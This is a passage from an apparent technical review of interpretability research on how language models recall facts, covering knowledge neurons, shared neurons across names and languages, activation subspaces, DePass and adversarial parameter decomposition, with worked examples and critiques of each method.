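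A neuron can also recur across prompts for reasons unrelated to the fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons push the model towards common function words and do not store facts.

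The rise is surprising, because setting a neuron with a positive score to zero should, on its own, lower the probability. Perhaps the neurons act differently together, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. The experiment covers only one layer of a very small model, and tracing usually places recall in earlier layers. But it shows why a high consistency score is not enough either, since neurons that respond to almost every prompt would raise the score of every fact.

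### The same method also finds grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* used attribution to look for neurons that handle the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, which is a matter of grammar rather than fact. In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. When the researchers inserted pairs such as "those horses" into 1,000 sentences and repeated the search, they found the plural neuron for every pair with "these" or "those". They found the singular neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% with "that".

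These neurons were in the same upper layers as those for facts, and similarly few were involved. Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of "several" and "both", which require a plural noun. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which doesn't require one but often comes before one. The study therefore reaches the same conclusion about these neurons as about ROME's edits.

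Zeroing the neurons also rarely reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong determiner, doing so in at most 5.2% of cases. In an earlier evaluation that the study cites, edits to knowledge neurons changed a model's factual answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A 29% fall in probability often leaves the original answer as the most probable one.

Other researchers have since used similar methods to find neurons for truthfulness, in *Truth Neurons* (2025), and for social bias, in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026). Attribution finds neurons that affect a chosen output, regardless of why they affect it. The grammar result is encouraging for the key-matching claim because a single key can respond to the same feature in many different sentences, but this doesn't imply that a single key holds a fact.

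### Neurons that can replace each other

Erasing one wording's neurons leaves other wordings intact, perhaps for the simpler reason that other neurons can stand in for the erased ones. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023), by members of the same research group, describes sets of interchangeable neurons. It calls them degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. Removing part of such a set has little effect on the answer, but removing all of it has a large effect.

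For example, suppose a model gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.80 as the capital of Tanzania. The probability falls to 0.78 without one neuron and to 0.77 without another, but to 0.30 without both. Either neuron is enough to keep the probability high, so the pair qualifies. The researchers tested only pairs because the number of possible sets doubles with every neuron added to the search. Larger sets may exist, but the researchers could not detect them.

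If two wordings activate different members of such a set, attribution identifies different neurons, and erasing one member leaves the other available. When both members are active together, attribution may miss them both, because the formula gives low scores to neurons the model can do without. This resembles, at the level of single neurons, the alternative layer paths that Hochman and colleagues found. On this account, the key-matching claim holds, but a fact has several keys. Neither input similarity nor the overall similarity of hidden states determines which key a prompt will match.

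### Rewordings in newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the consistency analysis on a newer model, but some have compared circuits, the networks of components and connections that a model uses for a task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on rating tasks. The researchers reworded "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" as an instruction to rate the sentence's acceptability, and in a stronger version also renamed labels such as "Sentence:". The overlap in components stayed above 45% in every comparison, but the connections between them changed.

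*Query Circuits* (2025) found less overlap. It traced circuits of 500 connections each for different phrasings of one randomly selected query, and 66 connections appeared in all of them. Both studies suggest that rewordings share only part of a mechanism. However, the tasks were not factual recall, and overlap is easier to obtain between components than between neurons because a model has far fewer components.

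Rewording can also change the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) used five wordings to ask Llama-3.2-3B to count repeated tokens. Two wordings gave the correct answer, 10, two gave 8, and one gave 14. The researchers also multiplied the hidden state before layer 26 by the unembedding matrix to see which number scored highest. That number was 10 both for the wording that led to 14 and for one of the two that led to the correct answer. Hidden states with the same top-scoring number can therefore lead to different outputs, so a test of the claim about hidden-state similarity has to compare more than that number.

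### Neurons shared across names and languages

The clearest recent evidence for shared neurons concerns the subject of a question. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation whatever the prompt asks about it. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After standardising the activations against ordinary prompts, they ranked neurons by

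stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

A neuron with activations of 9, 10 and 11 scores about 122. One with activations of 2, 10 and 18 has the same average but scores about 15 because its activations vary more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of 200 well-known subjects.

Reversing the sign of the Barack Obama neuron's activation and tripling its size cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed above 99%. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. Yona and colleagues also replaced names with "X" and activated one subject's neuron at that position. Qwen then ranked the correct first token in its top five for 63.3% of the 109 questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron. The 63.3% figure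 is somewhat optimistic because they tuned the activation strength for each subject.

Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to one neuron, variants of "FBI" to another, and the name of Paris in several languages to a third. Because these forms have different tokens and input embeddings, the shared neurons are evidence against the input-similarity claim and for a shared key. But the published list of neurons suggests that some respond to a word rather than to a subject. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in other model families.

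These findings don't contradict Chen and colleagues' results, because the neurons may have different functions. The neurons that Yona and colleagues studied help to identify the subject early on, while Dai and colleagues looked for neurons at the position of the answer, mostly in the top layers. Given two wordings of a question, a model could use the same neuron to recognise France but different ones to produce "Paris".

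Chen and colleagues (2023) studied translations by identifying knowledge neurons in English and Chinese separately and keeping those found in both. Editing these neurons changed a fact in both languages. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, considered neurons found from a single query too uncertain, so they combined scores across several wordings in each of seven languages. Suppressing or amplifying the resulting neurons affected the same fact in various languages. Because both methods search for shared neurons, they show that such neurons exist, but not that recalling a fact depends mostly on them.

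*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier work on the BLOOM model in which similar languages did not necessarily share many neurons. According to *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), neurons important for all the languages tested make up only about 0.3% of a model's neurons, but the proportion tends to be higher in models with stronger multilingual abilities.

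What two prompts share may be easier to find in directions in the model's hidden states than in single neurons. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identified subspaces of hidden states that control a grammatical feature in one language, then intervened on the same subspaces in another. It found shared mechanisms for each feature across fifteen languages and four models. Many neurons can read from or write to such a subspace, so two prompts can share a direction even if attribution reports different neurons for each.

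## Measuring which activation directions a text needs

If prompts share hidden-state directions more than they share single neurons, it makes sense to count the directions each text needs and compare them across texts. A weight that reads only from directions absent from a text's hidden states has no effect on how the model processes that text. If texts on different topics needed entirely different directions, they would therefore also use different parts of the model.

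The simplest way to count the directions a text needs comes from *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024), a pseudonymous post on the online forum LessWrong. The post describes an attempt to find the subspace that holds a text's meaning by removing directions from the model until the text became less probable.

### Projecting the model onto one text's directions

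Llama3-8b has 32 layers, and its hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and stack the hidden states of all tokens and layers into one matrix M, with one hidden state per row.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition, M = USV. The rows of V are perpendicular directions of length 1. The diagonal of S contains a singular value for each direction, which measures how much of the stacked states lies along it. The largest comes first.
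3. Keep the top n directions and build the matrix P_n that projects any vector onto them.
4. Run the model again with every layer's update projected in this way, so that output = input + f(input)P_n, where f is the layer.
5. Search for the n at which the text becomes as probable as it is in the unmodified model.

For example, suppose the stacked states are (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The first direction is (1, 0), with a singular value of √18, or about 4.2, and the second is (0, 1), with a singular value of 1. With n = 1, a layer that would have added (2, 5) to the residual stream adds only (2, 0).

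A short, repetitive text about happiness and the meaning of life needed 1,886 directions, or 46% of the space. As a check, tailcalled had the model write new text using only these directions. Even without a prompt, it produced broken sentences about being happy. The unmodified model mostly wrote mathematics exercises when given no prompt, so the 1,886 directions favour the original topic.

The text may need far fewer directions than the count, because the method always keeps the directions with the largest singular values. If the text needed only the 1st and the 1,886th, the method would still have to keep all 1,886 before the text recovered.

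The number of directions a text needs also depends on its length. The stack has 32 rows per token, and a matrix can't have more non-zero singular values than rows, so the stack supplies at most 32 directions per token. Each layer's update is the difference between two successive hidden states, so nearly all the updates already lie within those directions, and projecting onto all of them changes almost nothing. A ten-token text could therefore hardly need more than about 320 directions, whatever it was about. This text has a little over 70 tokens, which gives a limit of about 2,300. The 1,886 directions are less than half of the space but roughly 80% of that limit.

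### How much overlap chance would produce

To compare two texts, tailcalled multiplied their projection matrices and summed the squared entries of the product. The total equals the sum of the squared cosines between every direction of one text and every direction of the other. It is zero if the two subspaces are perpendicular and k if they are the same k-dimensional subspace.

The chance level follows from a symmetry argument. A vector of length 1 in d dimensions has squared coordinates that sum to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, no coordinate is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The part of the vector inside a subspace of k₂ dimensions then has an average squared length of k₂/d. A text with k₁ directions contributes k₁ such terms, so

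expected overlap = k₁k₂/d

Two texts that each need 1,886 directions would have an overlap of 1,886²/4,096, or about 868, by chance. The overlap is this large because a typical direction from one text has 46% of its squared length inside the other text's subspace. It isn't a count of shared directions, since two random subspaces of this size usually have no direction exactly in common when 1,886 + 1,886 is less than 4,096.

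The experiment compared four texts: the one about happiness, an explanation of relativity, a congratulatory message and a list of English words with French translations. For every pair of texts, the overlap in directions was within about 1% of the chance level. tailcalled found this surprising, since English texts should share some directions for grammar and each subject should have some of its own.

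A larger test used 1,291 texts that the model had written without a prompt. Another singular value decomposition, of the directions from all the texts together, estimated how many texts used each direction. The most common directions appeared in nearly all the texts, and the least common appeared in about 625, or roughly half. tailcalled concluded that Llama3-8b has no directions reserved for one domain, but that some must at least favour certain domains, because otherwise adding vectors to the residual stream could not steer the model towards a topic.

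The sample weakens that conclusion because most of the 1,291 texts were mathematics exercises. A direction needed only for mathematics would have seemed necessary for almost all texts.

The spread of the counts also suggests that the subspaces are not random. If each text used a given direction with a fixed probability, independently of the other texts, the number of texts using it would have a standard deviation of at most 18. The actual counts range from 625 to nearly 1,291, which is far too wide a spread. Some directions must be useful to almost every text, as one would expect of directions for grammar. The overlap between two texts can still be close to chance because it averages over thousands of directions.

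### A null result and its possible causes

tailcalled called the outcome "kind of a null result" from a few days' work and offered three explanations. Superposition may lead the model to use every direction it has for many purposes. Combining all the layers may hide directions that have a different meaning in each. Or the model may rely on general methods that apply to any text, and less on separate stores of facts. The post also lists choices that could have changed the result, such as ranking directions by singular value, looking only at the probability of the original text, and counting each direction as simply used or unused.

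Ranking by singular value may be the most serious of these problems, because a direction along which hidden states vary a lot need not affect the output. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state ranges from −50 to 50 and the second from −1 to 1, but later layers use only the second. The first direction has a much larger singular value, but removing it leaves the output unchanged, while removing the second ruins the answer.

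GPT-2 Small shows the same mismatch. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In one comparison, they ranked the directions of the hidden state by variance, divided them into 11 groups, and replaced the values in each group with those from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order. The 32 directions with the most variance held 78% of the total variance but produced only about 4% of the groups' summed effect on the answer.

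Pooling directions across layers can completely hide differences between texts. For example, in a model with two layers and two dimensions, text A might use (1, 0) in the first layer and (0, 1) in the second, while text B does the reverse. The texts share no direction at either layer, but each text's pooled directions span the whole plane, so their overlap is maximal.

### Learning the subspaces from data

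Huang and Hahn searched for a way to divide the whole space into subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, rather than ranking directions by variance. They worked on one layer at a time, which avoids the pooling problem, and did not specify in advance what the subspaces should represent.

Their idea is that many properties of a text exclude each other. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "under", so a model can pack all the possible previous tokens into one small subspace. A property such as position in the text varies separately and can have its own subspace. Suppose two properties each have 10 possible values. In a subspace that holds one property, hidden states fall into 10 places, so most have a close neighbour. In a subspace that mixes the two, they spread over up to 100 places, so neighbours are farther apart.

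The method therefore rotates the space to reduce the distance between each hidden state and its nearest neighbour within every subspace. It starts with small subspaces of equal size. During training, it regularly estimates the mutual information between subspaces (how much the contents of one reveal about another's) and merges pairs with high mutual information.

In the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn found 11 subspaces with between 32 and 128 dimensions each. One held the previous token, another the position in the text, another the topic, and another whether the current token had occurred before. Five held slightly different information about the last few tokens. They could not interpret the remaining two.

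If this description is right, it offers another explanation for the LessWrong result. Every text has a previous token, a position and a topic, so every text would use all of these subspaces. A text about relativity and one about happiness would differ in their values in the topic subspace, which a list of used and unused directions can't record. Prompts about France and Japan could likewise use the same country subspace and still lead to different capitals.

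### Patching the learned subspaces

Huang and Hahn tested whether the subspaces affect the model's output, using five pieces of information that earlier research had located in GPT-2 Small. Four came from sentences about Mary and John. The fifth was the starting year in prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. They replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from an altered prompt and measured how the output changed.

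If a subspace corresponds to a single property, nearly all of the effect should come from that subspace. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. With ten subspaces, it is 0 if all have equal effects and 0.9 if one has the entire effect. Because a very large subspace could score well just by containing everything, they also computed it for the effect per dimension and per unit of variance. These are the averages over all tests and versions:

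| How the space was divided | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |
| Random directions | 0.21 |
| Directions ranked by variance, two arrangements | 0.32 and 0.38 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions | 0.56 |
| Learned subspaces | 0.71 |

In the test of the starting year, patching one learned 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, and patching the next most important subspace lowered it by 5.4 points. The first subspace accounted for less than 4% of the variance. Two others together accounted for about 40%, but patching them lowered the probability by only 1.2 and 0.7 points.

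The results were weaker for the repeated name itself ("John" in the example), where the unadjusted coefficient was 0.50, below the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory. The headline figure is also somewhat optimistic, because they used these same tests to choose the best of 24 training settings. The averages for those settings ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

Patching part of a hidden state can also create an effect that doesn't exist in normal use. Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional hidden state varies between −1 and 1 but later layers ignore it, while the second is always 0 in real text but would change the answer if it weren't. Patching the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), which changes the answer even though the diagonal plays no part in the model's ordinary computation. Huang and Hahn argue that their method would avoid this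 diagonal, because in real text the components along (1, 1) and (1, −1) would predict each other perfectly.

### Separate subspaces for stored facts and the prompt

The experiment most relevant to how prompts select knowledge used prompts that contradict what the model has learned. For example, a prompt contains the false claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks for the field of his prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time.

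Huang and Hahn patched in hidden states from two altered prompts. One replaced Planck with an invented person throughout, so the model had no stored fact to recall. The other made that replacement only in the false statement, so the model could no longer connect the statement to Planck. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 552 prizewinners and Gemma-2-2B on 719, all people whose field the model could recall.

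In a 1,536-dimensional middle layer of Qwen, patching one 256-dimensional subspace from the first altered prompt made the model give the prompt's answer every time. Patching the same subspace from the second altered prompt did not change the rate of recalled answers. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying of the prompt's answer. Gemma also had subspaces that affected one route and hardly affected the other. Simpler ways of dividing the space tended to produce subspaces that affected both routes.

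This is good evidence that recalling a fact and copying one from the text depend on different directions. It doesn't prove that the 256 dimensions contain the fact itself, because they might instead hold the person's identity, which later layers need to look the fact up. The researchers searched for other texts with similar contents in this subspace. They found that partway through a name, the subspace indicated little more than "a first name". Once there were enough tokens to identify the person, it could indicate that the person was an economist. This fits the causal tracing account, in which middle MLP layers add stored facts at the last token of the subject's name.

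### DePass: separating language from meaning

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits each hidden state into chosen parts that add up to the whole, then follows each part separately through the model's remaining layers. It keeps every attention share and every neuron's output at its value from the normal run, so the parts still add up to the model's actual hidden state at the end.

The difficult step is dividing a neuron's output between the parts. DePass takes the inner product of each part with the neuron's key and applies softmax, so two parts with inner products of 2 and 1 receive 73% and 27% of the output. This rule identified important tokens better than two alternatives, but it is a convention. It gives a positive share even to a part with an inner product of −1, which lowers the neuron's total input.

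To separate language from meaning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hong and colleagues translated factual prompts into several languages and trained a linear classifier to recognise the language from the hidden state. The directions the classifier used formed the "language subspace", and the directions perpendicular to them formed the "semantic subspace". The researchers split the layer 15 hidden states into these two parts and multiplied each part's final vector by the unembedding matrix.

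For a question about the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, the top tokens were:

| Language of the question | From the language subspace | From the semantic subspace |
|---|---|---|
| English | a, the, an | Dutch, dut, reported |
| French | né, consid, de | Dutch, holland, Holland |
| German | nicht, keine, eine | Dutch, Holl, Hol |

The semantic subspace thus holds the answer to the question in every language, which supports the claim that translations converge in directions that don't encode language. But we would expect this result, because a classifier for a handful of languages uses only a handful of directions, which leaves almost all of the 4,096 dimensions in the semantic subspace. The more informative result is that the few language directions carry so much about the choice of function words.

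The separation was less clean in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For a question about where Charles Alfred Pillsbury died, "Minneapolis" was the top token in the semantic part for French, German and Spanish, but was not in the top five for English. Hong and colleagues also show that vectors from the language subspace cluster by language, but they built that subspace from a classifier trained to tell the languages apart.

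In another experiment, the researchers added a false statement to each prompt and trained a probe to find a direction that indicates untruthfulness. They then used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most along that direction, and removed them. On CounterFact, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 60.6% of questions correctly without the false statement and 3.3% with it. Removing the tokens raised accuracy to 59.2%, while an earlier method, which removes tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful, raised it to 16.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the earlier method worked better for both Qwen2 models, by 8.2 and 3.6 percentage points.

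DePass can therefore often trace a direction back to the words that produced it. But because it holds attention fixed, it can't show how a direction affects where the model attends. For example, if the language of a prompt changes which tokens an attention head reads from, the language part doesn't include that effect.

### Do subspaces compete?

A prompt may activate several subspaces that favour different answers. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) propose that such subspaces take part in "biased competition". The term comes from vision research, where several objects compete for the brain's response and attention favours one. In their account, MLP layers add many possible continuations to the residual stream, and the model's attention selects the one that fits the surrounding words. For example, "London" could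 lead to the United Kingdom or to finance.

Lee and Vijayan conjecture this competition in the discussion at the end of their paper, but their experiments test a narrower idea. They gave six models 200 prompts for each of six tasks, such as naming capitals or antonyms, with five worked examples per prompt. The 30 directions with the most variance accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in the hidden states. This is compatible with the 1,886 directions in the LessWrong experiment, because a few directions can hold most of the variance while the exact probabilities depend on many directions with less variance.

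For each direction, they then tested whether a linear formula could predict the answer's hidden state:

a = αq + βs + γ

Here a, q and s are the coordinates, along that direction, of the answer, the query and the separator between them, and the other three numbers are fitted constants. For the best three directions, the average R² ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the model and task, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 in shuffled controls. On the capitals task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.96, compared with 0.02 in the shuffled control.

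These scores show a strong linear relationship, but that relationship may have little to do with capitals. A direction that only encoded whether a token belonged to the first or the fifth example would also have similar coordinates for the query, separator and answer, and shuffling would remove that relationship too. Coordinates along the best direction also differed between correct and incorrect answers in many layers, but this is also a correlation. A perturbation test is more direct, but the perturbation had almost no effect for Gemma 3 on the task of matching products with companies.

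None of these measurements shows one subspace suppressing another. Huang and Hahn's experiment with "Physics" and "Literature" comes closer, since disabling the route to one answer makes the model give the other. But softmax produces this trade-off even if the subspaces never interact. If both answers have a logit of 3 and no other token matters, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering one logit to 0 raises the other answer's probability to 95% without changing its logit. Showing competition inside the model would require strengthening one subspace and finding that the activation's component in the other shrinks in later layers.

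## Decomposing the weights to see which parts an input uses

Parameter decomposition is a method for finding the weights a model uses to turn information into an answer. It splits the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces, then searches for the few that are enough to reproduce the model's output on a given input. Directions in hidden states describe what a model represents while it reads a text, but they don't show which weights use that information. Two texts can share a direction while later weights respond to it in only one of them.

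Bushnaq and colleagues developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the version that has made the most progress in decomposing a complete language model. It builds on attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, whose developers had tested them mainly on toy models.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

VPD approximates each weight matrix W by a sum of parameter subcomponents:

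W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_c^T

Each subcomponent takes the inner product of a hidden state x with v_c and multiplies u_c by the result, which gives (v_c·x)u_c. If v_c = (1, 1) and u_c = (0, 2), the state (3, 1) has an inner product of 4 with v_c, so the subcomponent adds 4 × (0, 2) = (0, 8) to the output.

Every matrix has infinitely many such splits, and some use fewer pieces than others on the model's typical inputs. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix that returns its input unchanged can be split into one piece that reads and writes (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0, 1). It can also be split into pieces that read and write the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), with each piece scaled by ½. The input (1, 0) uses only one piece of the first split but both pieces of the second. If most inputs are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split gives the shorter account of what each input uses.

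VPD searches for a way to split a weight matrix into subcomponents so that each input needs as few of them as possible. It allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so separate subcomponents can read features that are in superposition. A remainder matrix holds whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training pushes it towards zero.

### Predicting which subcomponents matter

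Alongside the subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network that predicts a causal importance g for every subcomponent at every token position. To check the predictions, they multiply each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number from 0 to 1, run the model, and compare its output with the original. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can take any strength, and one with g = 0.4 can fall no lower than 0.4.

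VPD requires every combination of partial removals of the unimportant subcomponents to preserve the output. If the test only removed them all at once, a useless decomposition could pass it. Such a decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for every training text, chosen to give the right output and marked as the only important one for that text. These subcomponents would amount to a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from them about the model's computation. VPD's test rules this out because it includes removals that leave other texts' subcomponents switched on.

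The same requirement accounts for subcomponents that cancel each other. If one adds (5, 0) and another adds (−5, 0), removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both count as important. The requirement also accounts for interchangeable subcomponents, which a test that removes one at a time would miss. Some masks would remove both, so at least one must have a high causal importance, though which one may be arbitrary.

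The training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the values of r are random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when gradient ascent chooses the values of r that do the most damage |
| Importance minimality | The sum of g^p over all subcomponents and positions |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
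| Remainder size | The squared entries of the remainder matrix |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty for an importance of 0.1 is only 0.01 when p = 2 but about 0.40 when p = 0.4, so the lower exponent pushes small values to zero.

Frequency minimality discourages a subcomponent from serving two unrelated purposes, which can happen if large positive inner products serve one and large negative ones the other. For a subcomponent that is fully important at s positions, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). This expression is about 9,970 for one subcomponent at 1,000 positions but totals about 8,970 for two at 500 positions each, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the penalty.

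The adversarial term is the main addition to the earlier methods. Sampling r at random tests the decomposition's average performance and can miss rare combinations that ruin the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this term, a search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

### How much of a small model each token uses

They applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million weights that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The decomposition gave the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices a total of 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. At an average token position, 205 of those in use (2.1%) had a causal importance above zero. This averages eight or nine per matrix, although each matrix can have up to 768 independent directions. Of the 205, 92 were in the last layer and only 19 in the second.

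The decomposition left out the embedding matrix, which this model also uses for unembedding. The matrix has 50,277 rows of 768 numbers, which make up more than half of the model's weights. VPD therefore describes what happens after the model looks up the input embeddings, and can't show whether the matrix itself has a useful structure.

The 205 subcomponents also reproduce the model only approximately. The next table gives the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next token. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. Every row except the first leaves out the remainder matrix.

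| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means the probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth on a typical prediction. Models improve slowly in the later stages of training, so a rise of this size undoes most of their progress. Random masks give a better result than keeping only the important subcomponents, so the supposedly unimportant ones contribute something.

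An adversarial search exposes a larger weakness by choosing masks for the unimportant subcomponents that push the output as far as possible from the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8, so the masks found after 160 and 320 steps ruin the output completely.

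Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to survive every such search. Suppose superposition makes 1,000 unused subcomponents each add a little noise, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise sums to zero, but a search that removes only the negative subcomponents leaves +5. To make this kind of selective removal harder, the evaluation has to use the same values of r for all the texts in a batch. They still expect that much greater robustness is possible, but don't know how much is enough. Until that is settled, the 205 subcomponents are better understood as the main contributors than as everything the model uses.

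### A strong match with no effect

There are two ways to say that a subcomponent is active. Its subcomponent activation is

a_c = ‖u_c‖(v_c·x)

or the inner product of its read direction with the hidden state, scaled by the length of the vector it writes. This measures how strongly the subcomponent matches the input at its own matrix. Causal importance instead estimates whether the final output depends on the subcomponent.

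A subcomponent can contribute equally to a neuron's input for two hidden states but affect the neuron's output for only one of them. Suppose two subcomponents feed the same ReLU neuron. Subcomponent A contributes 3 times the hidden state's inner product with (1, 0), and B contributes −10 times its inner product with (0, 1). For the hidden state (2, 0), A contributes 6 and B contributes 0, so the neuron outputs 6. Removing A would reduce the output to 0. For (2, 1), A again contributes 6, but B contributes −10, so the total is −4 and the neuron outputs 0. Removing A would change the total to −10, and the output would still be 0.

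| Hidden state | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Neuron output | Output without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

A matches both states equally well but affects only the first. In the second, B is the important subcomponent, because the neuron would fire without B. Bushnaq and colleagues' model uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, so removing A in the second case would change the result by about 0.0001 rather than zero. A match can also have no effect on the output if a later layer cancels what the subcomponent wrote or no attention head reads from that position.

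One subcomponent in the model's third layer responds to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it activates strongly and has a causal importance of 1 at "do" and at the first "like", which is a verb. At the second "like", a preposition with the same input embedding, its activation is still 2.9, but its causal importance is 0.

The key-matching claim correctly describes what each matrix adds, but it does not fully explain which knowledge appears in the output. A subcomponent needs a nonzero inner product with its input to affect the answer. Even when the inner product is large, what the subcomponent adds can have no effect on the answer, and superposition makes such cases common. Which knowledge appears also depends on what else the prompt has activated.

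Causal importance also has weaknesses. A network predicts it, and that network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it describes. The network takes in the hidden states of every layer, at later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its predictions can therefore reflect the whole computation, but they don't explain why a subcomponent matters.

A subcomponent can also have high causal importance without the prompt having selected it. In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together they make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention, while removing most other query subcomponents changed it very little. Some of the 205 subcomponents at a typical position are therefore ones that almost every text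 uses.

### From "princess" to "her"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". To find out how it makes this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps this one prediction intact under random and adversarial masks, and found a set of 150. They then estimated how strongly these influenced one another and traced the two strongest paths to the output.

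The first path starts at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first MLP layer read the word's input embedding and write a signal. This signal is common for female names and text about women, but also appears in some scientific contexts. In the last layer, attention copies the signal from "princess" to "lost", where another subcomponent uses it to raise the score of "her". Removing this last subcomponent changes the model's top prediction to "his". The attention step is part of a general pattern of attending to the previous token, so the prompt determines what attention copies but has little influence on which token it copies from.

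The second path starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to the verb, and others in the third layer then raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it. This path supplies the type of word, and the first path supplies its gender.

The gender path resembles the route that tracing experiments found for the attributes of a named subject. In this case study, though, gender is part of an ordinary word's meaning, so the study doesn't show that facts about particular people or places follow the same route.

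A less demanding search, which tested only one fixed set of masks, found just six subcomponents, almost exactly those on the two main paths. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. They also produced "her" after "The lady lost". However, they don't fully explain the prediction, because they don't suppress the other parts of the model that favour different words. Choosing the masks for the other subcomponents adversarially reduced the probability to below 0.0005. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since adversarial masks lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443 for that set.

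For "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", the robust set contained 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the "princess" set, 95 also appeared in the "prince" set at the same positions, including those on the path from the verb. Changing one word thus replaced about a third of the subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless a female signal overrides it.

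Each subcomponent has separate read and write directions, so researchers can change its effect without changing what it responds to. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. In key-value terms, the edit kept the key and replaced the value. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects, and the researchers had deliberately picked an easy case.

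### Transcoders and attribution graphs

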